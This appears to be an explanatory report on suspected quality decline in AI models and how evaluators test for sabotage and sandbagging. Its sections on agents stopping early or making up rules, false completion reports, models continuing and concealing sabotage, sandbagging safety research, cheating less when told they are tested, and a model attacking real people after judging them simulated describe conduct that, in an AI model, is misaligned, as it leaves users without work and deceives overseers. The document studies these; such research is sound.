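Codex users could also choose GPT-5.2 and test it themselves. In the ChatGPT case, Turley described the other model as either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive conversations, and users reportedly couldn't select that version. They could still ask which model was active. With Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the silent safeguard had altered the model, or select the altered version to test it. OpenAI also treated the missing message in Codex as a gap to fix, whereas Anthropic had designed its safeguard to work without a message.

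## Service faults and working habits that look like a hidden limit

Twice in the year before Anthropic released Fable 5, users complained that Claude was getting worse. They were right both times, but Anthropic hadn't set out to restrict the model. Server bugs caused the decline in August 2025, and changes to Anthropic's coding product caused the one in spring 2026. OpenAI had a similar problem when it launched GPT-5. In all three cases the company eventually published the cause, so we can compare what users saw with what had gone wrong.

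### Three server bugs in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users began reporting worse or inconsistent answers from Claude, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On September 17, Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, that three unrelated bugs had overlapped.

The most widespread fault was a routing error. Starting on August 5, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

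The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. One user could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. A user whose messages were misrouted might well have concluded that Anthropic had singled out their account.

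Anthropic introduced the other two bugs on August 25. Both affected how the server picks the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model outputs. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. The other bug appeared when a code change exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for Google's TPU chips. The fault sometimes made the server drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to two other models. It depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

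The problem also varied with how people reached the model. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The two token bugs didn't affect either service. A customer who tried the same prompts through Amazon would probably have found Sonnet 4 working normally.

User complaints about the decline jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a traffic change that looked routine. Its tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a record on its status page, shows that the company had opened an incident by early September and identified the causes by September 12. Anthropic published its full explanation 43 days after the routing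 error began and 19 days after it became much worse.

Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues*). Outsiders can't check this directly, but the symptoms support it. Some English answers contained Thai characters, which a company would have no reason to add if it wanted to save on computing.

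### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic began investigating a new set of complaints in early March 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. The servers and the model weights were fine this time. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who used the API directly.

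| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

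Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort on purpose. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but people still complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic then added notices and a more prominent effort selector. Most users stayed on medium, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change. Users may not connect a worse answer with its cause, even when the product displays a notice about it.

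The deleted reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume old sessions by clearing that reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it was doing so. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the servers could no longer reuse stored work. Customers could easily suspect a hidden limit when an agent repeats itself, chooses strange tools and uses up a paid allowance quickly.

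Anthropic took more than a week to find this bug. It had gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments had also hidden it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it. Afterwards, Anthropic gave Claude the faulty code changes and the surrounding code to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The instruction to write less told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this line had lowered scores on one test by about 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The 100-word limit may also have left Claude less room to mention what had gone wrong, though Anthropic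 doesn't report that effect.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how each change affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, so complaints varied widely with the date and the features people used. The early reports looked to Anthropic much like the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting when it introduced it, but did not explain the deleted reasoning for four weeks or the instruction to write less for one week.

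In the same account, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". That is true of the model weights, but the company had knowingly chosen a default that made the product's answers slightly worse. Forty-seven days later, in June, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to weaken some answers silently, which gave readers who remembered the April assurance good reason to be angry.

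### The broken switcher at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI explained its own fault within about a day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic router to choose which version of the model answered each prompt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists regular, mini, nano and pro versions, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. Part of this system, the autoswitcher, stopped working for much of the launch day, so many people got their first impression of GPT-5 from a version that didn't suit their question.

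Users complained before OpenAI told them about the fault. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the broken autoswitcher had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman also promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Without that information, users couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was weak or the autoswitcher had picked the wrong model.

The fault probably doesn't account for all the complaints. Altman said OpenAI was also adjusting how the router decided between models, which suggests it had sometimes chosen badly even when it was working. Some users preferred the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI let paying subscribers go back to it. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) argues that the company's leaders had promised so much during a long wait that an ordinary improvement was bound to disappoint people.

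### Changed behavior mistaken for lost ability

A model can also seem to have lost an ability when only its habits have changed. The classic dispute about this came in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that OpenAI had quietly made GPT-4 worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions. Accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

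Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days, in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023). All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version could really tell whether a number was prime. OpenAI's update had changed the model's usual guess, so its measured accuracy collapsed on a test made up entirely of primes.

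The programming result came from a formatting habit. The June version tended to surround its code with marks that chat software uses to display code neatly. The researchers had tried to run the whole reply, marks included, so it failed whether or not the code was correct. In a later version of the study, they removed the extra text, and the June model did better than the March one. They also added numbers that weren't prime and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked.

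Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original tests didn't show a loss of ability, but the change in behavior was real and could do serious damage. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, it might have broken after the update. The company's engineers could have fixed this by stripping out the formatting marks around the code, but no change to their software would have restored a skill the model had lost.

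### Agents that stop early

Agents decide for themselves when a job is finished, so some of their habits matter more than formatting. An agent may write a plan or the code for an experiment and then stop. It may stop to ask for permission the user thought they had already given. It may also follow a rule it made up earlier in the task, which Anthropic calls overcaution. To a user who comes back hours later expecting results, all of these look like a refusal to work.

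Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Claude Mythos 5.2 "quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests", a figure from the model's system card. Stopping this early is a serious weakness in an agent meant to work on research problems unsupervised.

We can learn much less from the figure about why the model stopped. If it could answer some of the questions by reading existing results, it may have been right not to run any experiments. If the testers gave it faulty tools or very little time, it may have had no useful experiment to run. We would also need the rate for an older model, such as Opus 5.5, on the same tests. If Opus 5.5 quit 60% of the time, these agents would have a general weakness, but if it quit 10% of the time, something would have gone wrong with the new model.

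What the model reported afterwards matters most in judging an accusation of sabotage. If it said it had stopped before running anything, the user got a poor but honest result, whereas if it invented measurements, it deceived the user. The 63% figure alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also covers only research tests, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 abandons ordinary work such as fixing a website.

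In a test before release, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is incapable of research, either. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on its own Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its findings, though Anthropic could review and edit the text.

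One possible explanation is that a speedrun gives the agent a number to improve, while open-ended research leaves it to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, an open-ended research task and found that it chose poorly when deciding which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent that misjudges what to measure could easily decide that it has done enough.

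Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's training to limit Mythos 5.2's AI research skills also taught the model to give up sooner on research. The speedrun result counts somewhat against this, because training a language model quickly is close to the work Anthropic wanted to limit. But METR tested an early snapshot, which may have differed from the released model. Testers could learn more by giving the model similar problems from other fields. If it quit just as often in chemistry or economics, the AI research limit would be an unlikely cause.

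### False reports and unrequested changes

An agent that stops early does more harm if it reports that it has finished, because the user then builds on work that doesn't exist and may not find out until days later. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5's model made such false reports, both in real work and in summaries of failed coding sessions.

The instructions around a model can make false reports more likely. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow standing instructions to state something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be small. An app that instructs the model always to sound confident about finished work might therefore produce false reports that another app using the same model wouldn't. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-running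 deception, so most false reports are more likely to come from a bad habit than from sabotage, though monitoring can miss things.

Agents can also do more than the user asked. Breunig, who found Claude silently changing variables between experiments, thinks this happens because people get annoyed when an agent keeps checking in, so developers train it to make its own decisions. The agent fills gaps in its instructions with evidence from the user's files and whatever was common in its training. Those guesses are usually good on an ordinary website, but they may be wrong on an unusual experiment, and the agent produces more work than anyone has time to review.

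A developer's employees may notice these problems later than its customers do. Breunig points out that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI help decide what a model does by default, so even their vague instructions tend to work. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff had a related problem: they couldn't at first reproduce the faults that customers were reporting in Claude Code, partly because many of them used a different build. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the public build.

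Small omissions in a prompt can have large effects. Willison (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 pays close attention to who owns the code it is working on. In Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, it tended to add to the existing structure when the prompt didn't mention ownership. Someone who wanted a thorough cleanup might get another layer on top of the old code and think the model was being lazy. If adding a sentence about ownership produces the cleanup, the model was already capable of it.

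These habits can look more sinister than they are when the model is strong. In its June evaluation, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, yet it occasionally misread subtle instructions. Anthropic later found a similar mixture when it tested Mythos 5.2 on biology. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company rates the model highly for literature review and computational analysis but poorly for judging which technical details matter. In current models, the ability to do the hard part of a job often doesn't come with the ability to follow simple directions. People tend to assume it does, so they take the failure to be deliberate.

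### Signs that separate the causes

How suddenly the trouble began is one of four signs that can narrow down the cause of a bad result before anyone examines the trace. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a sudden decline usually means that someone changed the service, the product or the model. A slow decline is harder to interpret because it can also happen when the user's project grows or their expectations rise.

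It also helps to check whether the failures affect one subject or many. A server bug can affect any subject, while a deliberate limit normally applies to particular skills. According to Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2, as quoted by Breunig, the limit on AI research did not affect ordinary agentic coding or traditional machine-learning research. A failure while coding a shopping site would therefore point to another cause. The same post discloses that requests on a few topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, visibly fall back to Opus 5.

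Users can check whether the route of access is at fault by trying the same task through another route. In spring 2026, a developer who sent a failing task straight to the API, with effort set to high, would have avoided all three Claude Code problems. A limit trained into the model would still have appeared. One attempt on each route isn't enough, because some bugs are intermittent and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

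The model's own report is the least reliable of the four signs. A model may report falsely out of carelessness, or report honestly without knowing that a silent safeguard has weakened its work. The table lists the usual pattern for each cause, but real cases can have several causes.

| Cause | Onset | Subjects | Routes of access | The model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server fault | Sudden, often intermittent | All | Often one company's servers or one type of chip | Usually honest, sometimes garbled |
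| Product fault or changed setting | Sudden, often after an update | All, sometimes only in long or resumed sessions | One product, while the API works normally | Usually honest, but may be forgetful or too short |
| Missing ability | There from the model's release | One kind of task | All | Often confident and wrong |
| Trained-in limit | Arrives with a new model | The restricted skill and perhaps related ones | All | Usually honest about the work, with no mention of the limit |
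| Visible fallback | Sudden, in the middle of a task | Restricted subjects | All, except for vetted users | Honest if the notice reaches the user |
| Silent safeguard | Sudden, and may change with the wording | Restricted subjects | Potentially all | No sign that the answer is weaker |
| Working habit | Arrives with a new model or an unusual task | All, and worse in long or vaguely described tasks | All, but varies with the standing instructions | Sometimes false, though the trace shows what happened |
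| Sabotage by the model | Unpredictable | Probably tasks where the model has something to gain | Potentially all | False |

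## How evaluators test whether a model sabotages or holds back

A user who suspects sabotage usually has one bad result as evidence. Evaluators can test a model on hundreds of similar tasks, give it opportunities to misbehave, and compare what it did with what it reported. Some can also read its written reasoning or examine its internal activity. They ask separately whether the model can sabotage work without anyone noticing and whether it tends to do so when nobody has asked it to.

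### Ability and tendency

To test ability, evaluators tell the model to misbehave and measure how well it does. Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete suspicious side tasks during ordinary work without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was "significantly stronger than prior models" at this. That is worrying, but it isn't evidence that the model tends to misbehave without being told to, because it was following Anthropic's instructions.

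To test whether a model tends to sabotage its work, evaluators leave those instructions out. They give the model a normal job with a chance, and sometimes a motive, to spoil it, and then check what the model does.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm or because it isn't inclined to. Anthropic used both arguments for Opus 4.6. The company said its tests had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, and that the model couldn't reason secretly or plan well enough to get far against the company's safeguards. Arguments from inability weaken as models become more capable, so developers will have to rely more on evidence about what models are inclined to do, which is harder to get.

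Ability tests can also go wrong. In one test of whether Opus 4.6 could plan very rare misbehavior, Anthropic had so little success getting the model's best effort that it did not trust the result. It also told METR privately that the side-task experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

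### The UK institute's tests of Claude

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested whether four Claude models tend to sabotage AI safety research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* summarizes the results, and Kirk, Souly and colleagues give more detail in the paper of the same title.

Each model played a research agent working inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. Some tasks involved changing the behavior or autonomy of hypothetical future models. The model had to complete the whole task in Claude Code without human help. Other AI models then graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the grading.

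The institute had used a similar design in an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The researchers replaced a safety purpose with a general one and kept everything else the same to see whether the model objected to safety research in particular. They then also removed the threat to the model to see whether self-preservation made a difference.

None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed all of them to grading errors. All four models sometimes finished only part of a task, which Kirk and colleagues report separately from sabotage. This distinction matters for the complaints about Claude because an evaluator who counted every unfinished task as sabotage would have found many cases.

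The institute also ran a "continuation" test. A separate model generated realistic attempts to sabotage research, and the researchers cut these off at various points. The tested model then carried on from there, with the earlier reasoning and actions presented as its own. Ideally, it would point out the problem and fix it.

| Model | Sabotaged research unprompted | Actively continued sabotage | Presented the work as innocent despite reasoning about sabotage |
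|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Never | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | Never | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases where the model continued the sabotage and the earlier history included reasoning about it. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview's figure is so much higher than the others. Someone who read only the model's summary would usually have missed the problem.

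The 7% figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview sabotages real work, because few real tasks begin with a half-finished act of sabotage. One model could, however, take over such a task from another on a shared project. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but UK AISI considers that link unclear.

The zero for Opus 4.7 Preview is less reassuring than it looks, because that model was notably more likely than the others to notice unprompted that it was in a test. Kirk and colleagues also found that the models rarely recognized that they hadn't produced the earlier steps, which makes the continuation results somewhat more believable.

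The earlier study covered three Claude models and GPT-5. It found no confirmed sabotage either, but two of the models frequently refused to help with safety research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview almost never refused. This makes them more useful to safety researchers and the test more informative, since a model can't covertly sabotage a task it has refused to do.

Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios doesn't rule out a low rate. If we treat each scenario as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company running 100,000 similar tasks could have about 1,000 sabotaged. Repeated runs would lower that upper limit, but only for situations like the ones the institute tried. The results also don't necessarily apply to later models such as Mythos 5, in which the institute found the sevenfold rise that Simula's reviewers highlighted.

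### Telling sandbagging from inability

A low score looks the same whether a model is sandbagging or lacks the ability, so testers need other evidence that the model could have done better.

The simplest approach is stronger elicitation, though a score that stays low may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. METR raised this objection to Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had little ability to hide its reasoning, because Anthropic hadn't used strong methods such as further training. METR recommended using them.

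Further training on the task can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't, since it rewards the model directly for correct answers. But it can also teach the model things it didn't know. Testers can partly distinguish existing ability from new learning by training the model on some questions and testing it on others that need different facts. If it quickly improves on the test questions, it probably knew those facts already. This works for a biology quiz with an answer key, but less well for open-ended research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

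Further training can't show who caused the low score, either. If a little extra training restored Claude Fable 5.2's skill at writing chip code, the recovery might look just like that of a model that had been sandbagging, even though Anthropic had imposed the limit.

Testers can also compare scores across related tasks. A model that handles advanced chemistry but fails introductory questions on one sensitive topic deserves a closer look, though the developer may simply have left that topic out of training. Very low scores can be more revealing than moderately low ones. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses should get about 25 right. Its chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a score that low suggests that the model can identify the right answers and avoids them, or that a consistent misconception leads it to the wrong ones.

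Finally, testers can look for signs of holding back in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. UK AISI's 65% figure came from comparing reasoning with output. But reasoning can be ambiguous even when testers can see all of it. METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often justified incomplete solutions with phrases such as "directionally correct" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". A model might produce such phrases because it is hiding something, or because training rewarded it for making unfinished work sound finished.

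N8 Programs (2026) writes in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra sandbagging safety research. This report makes sandbagging harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it doesn't contradict the UK results in the table, which cover only Claude models from earlier in the year. N8 Programs argues that recent models that behave in such ways often express well-meaning motives. GLM-5.3, for example, reasoned that dishonest shortcuts could contaminate training data. Deliberately weak work could still mislead a safety researcher who relied on it, even if the model's motive was good.

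### How often auditors find sabotage

The best way to find out how well people detect sabotage is to plant some and ask them to look for it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, using a human expert in place of a misaligned model. The expert carried out 10 small AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions, each meant to change the project's main conclusion.

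Twenty-five auditors with varying experience completed 104 audits. Each audit allowed 90 minutes of active work, and the auditors knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use AI agents and run their own experiments, so they had more help than a customer checking a failed coding job would usually have.

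The auditors did little better than chance. Their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues measure the auditors' accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project gives a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1. The auditors got 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77.

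False accusations were common too. A cutoff that caught 51% of the sabotaged projects would also have flagged 31% of the honest ones. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and auditors flagged every project they thought was more likely than not to be sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags would be correct.

Auditors had even more trouble working out what the saboteur had done. The 12 projects contained 33 acts of sabotage, 17 of them serious enough to distort the main conclusion. Auditors fully identified an act 17% of the time and partly identified it 9% of the time. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 acts. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified the same serious flaw, but none noticed the other two.

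Many of the flaws were ones an honest researcher might introduce by accident. In one case, the saboteur trained a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version. Someone short of time or money could do the same, so an auditor who found the smaller dataset would still have to decide whether the change was deliberate.

The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.74, but fully identified only 26%. With so few projects, the differences between the AI and human auditors could be due to chance. Humans and models found different flaws, so using both would probably catch more than using either alone.

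These rates come from one human saboteur who knew the honest result before starting. A model sabotaging new research might not know which result it needed to change. But auditors identified less of the sabotage when the saboteur could choose which projects to attack. The study is better evidence of how hard it is to check research than of how often a model would try to sabotage it.

Anthropic has run similar tests on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. Models trained to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and needed intensive extra training to stop it from confessing. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to accidentally produce a model that subtly sabotages its work. However, the experiments mostly used older models, from Claude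 Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4. The testers could also check each confession against what they had trained the models to lie about or hide, whereas a user who gets a confession from Claude has nothing to check it against.

### What METR's review added

METR reviewed the February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

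METR thought some of the supporting arguments were considerably weaker than the conclusion. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognize many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic hadn't examined in depth how this changed the model's behavior. METR also knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but it hadn't checked the two models the same way.

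METR was also unconvinced by the evidence for limits on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's sabotage report included only this final result, but five of the employees had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

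METR also read all five redacted passages and concluded that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic revised the report partly in response to METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from its review of the new version.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, since the process was still a pilot, veto publication. METR reports that the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point about how training had changed between models. It wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

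Outside testing also depends on the developer granting access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. The institute could still find problems after launch, but Anthropic couldn't fix those before release. The institute evidently had some access to the next version, Mythos 5.2, because Mowshowitz lists a section on UK AISI testing in that model's system card. METR's pre-release work on Mythos 5.2 was about research ability, so the favorable findings aren't evidence against sabotage.

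### Models that notice the test

A test of tendency assumes the model would behave the same way in real work. UK AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. They may not always have considered the difference during the tests, but they could have.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*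 (cheema, 2026).

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without one, we can't tell how much the 43% should lower our trust in the other results. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained "low".

An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for the comparison, and calls the result very tentative.

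Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Opus 5.5 across peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, about 10% of the time compared with about 30%. But it exploited a badly designed grader on an ordinary coding task. Peralice's impression was that the two models lie and overclaim about equally often. If that is right, tests built around obvious temptations made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it was.

Awareness can also make behavior worse if a model decides that its situation isn't real. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they relied on. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered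 that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

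## Working out why a model failed at a task

Suppose a programmer leaves an agent running overnight to speed up a kernel. The agent reports success, but the new code runs slower than the old. The programmer, or a reporter who hears about it later, can check most of the possible causes without help from the company that made the model. They should consider intent last, because it is the hardest to establish and they will often find a more ordinary explanation first.

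### Save the trace and identify the model

The first step is to save the trace, because it is easy to lose. Software may shorten or delete old sessions, and a second attempt can overwrite the files from the first. A complete copy includes the prompt, any standing instructions and memory files, every command with its output, the changed files, the final report, the time, and settings such as effort. Sometimes the user's own instructions cause the problem, as when an old memory file contains an instruction to skip slow tests.

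In the kernel example, the trace could show how the agent came to report success, which a screenshot of its summary would not. If the agent never timed the new code, the false report was probably careless. If it timed the code on a machine that was busy with other work, it may have honestly reported a misleading number. If it saw that the code was slower and reported success anyway, that suggests deception.

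The next step is to find out exactly which model answered, since "Claude" refers to many models. Even Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can give different answers, because their safeguards differ. The session log is a better source than the model menu, because a fallback may have switched models partway through. The user should look for a notice throughout the session. If the model ran inside another company's app, the user can ask that company whether it received a reason for a block.

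A notice confirms that a safeguard acted, but a missing notice doesn't rule one out, since Fable 5 had a safeguard that gave no notice. Anthropic says it no longer weakens answers silently. If that is true, a missing notice is now stronger evidence that no safeguard acted than it was in June.

### Read the current card and look for faults

The user should then search the current system card and the launch post for the subject of the failed task, and read the card's changelog, which can show that an alarming passage is out of date. In *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, Faisal (2026) describes a November post that cited system card excerpts about interventions users couldn't see, and calls the excerpts unverified. The description matches the silent safeguard that Anthropic replaced in June, so the excerpts could be genuine without being evidence about a model released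 in November.

On June 3, six days after the date on its Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had tried to reproduce that section's work from the first version might have cut the model off too early and blamed the weaker results on a hidden restriction.

If the developer has disclosed a relevant limit, the user should write down what results to expect from it before running more tests. The prediction should be specific enough for a test to contradict, such as "about as good as Opus 5.5 at writing kernels" rather than "worse at AI research."

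Faults are the next thing to check for, because they can affect any subject and may have nothing to do with the model. Evidence of a fault may appear on the developer's status page, in the app's release notes, or in other users' reports from the same days. An empty status page doesn't rule one out. In both of its earlier episodes, Anthropic needed weeks to find and explain some of the causes, so it is worth checking again later. A reporter on a deadline can ask whether the developer has an open investigation.

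### Repeat the task and add comparisons

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so one bad result is weak evidence. If a model normally fails a task one time in five, a single failure is unremarkable, but five failures in five attempts would happen by chance only about once in 3,000. Each attempt should start in a new session with the original files, because an agent that can see its earlier mistake may build on it. Intermittent faults take more attempts to find, since a fault that affects 10% of requests has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten attempts.

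The user can then change one thing at a time. Running the task through the API instead of an app tests for a product fault, and raising the effort tests whether the model did too little work. In the kernel example, the programmer could add an instruction to time the code before and after the change and report both numbers. If the false reports stop, the model was able to do the checking, and the cause was probably a working habit.

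Testing other models on the same task helps show whether the task is reasonable. If several fail, the task may be too hard, or the files or instructions may be at fault. If a competitor's model succeeds, the task is possible, but that doesn't explain why the first model failed, because models have different strengths for many innocent reasons. When a developer has disclosed a limit by comparing a new model with an older one, the older model is the most useful one to test.

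Control tasks show whether the problem is confined to the restricted subject. For kernels, a suitable control might be speeding up a physics simulation that runs on ordinary processors. If the agent falsely reports speedups on that task as well, it probably has a general problem with checking its work. The controls should be about as hard as the kernel tasks, for example tasks that the older model passes at about the same rate.

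These comparisons are easy to bias by accident. Someone who already suspects sabotage may keep the tasks that went badly and drop the others. To prevent this, the user should choose the tasks and the standard for passing before seeing any results, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Testing a disclosed limit

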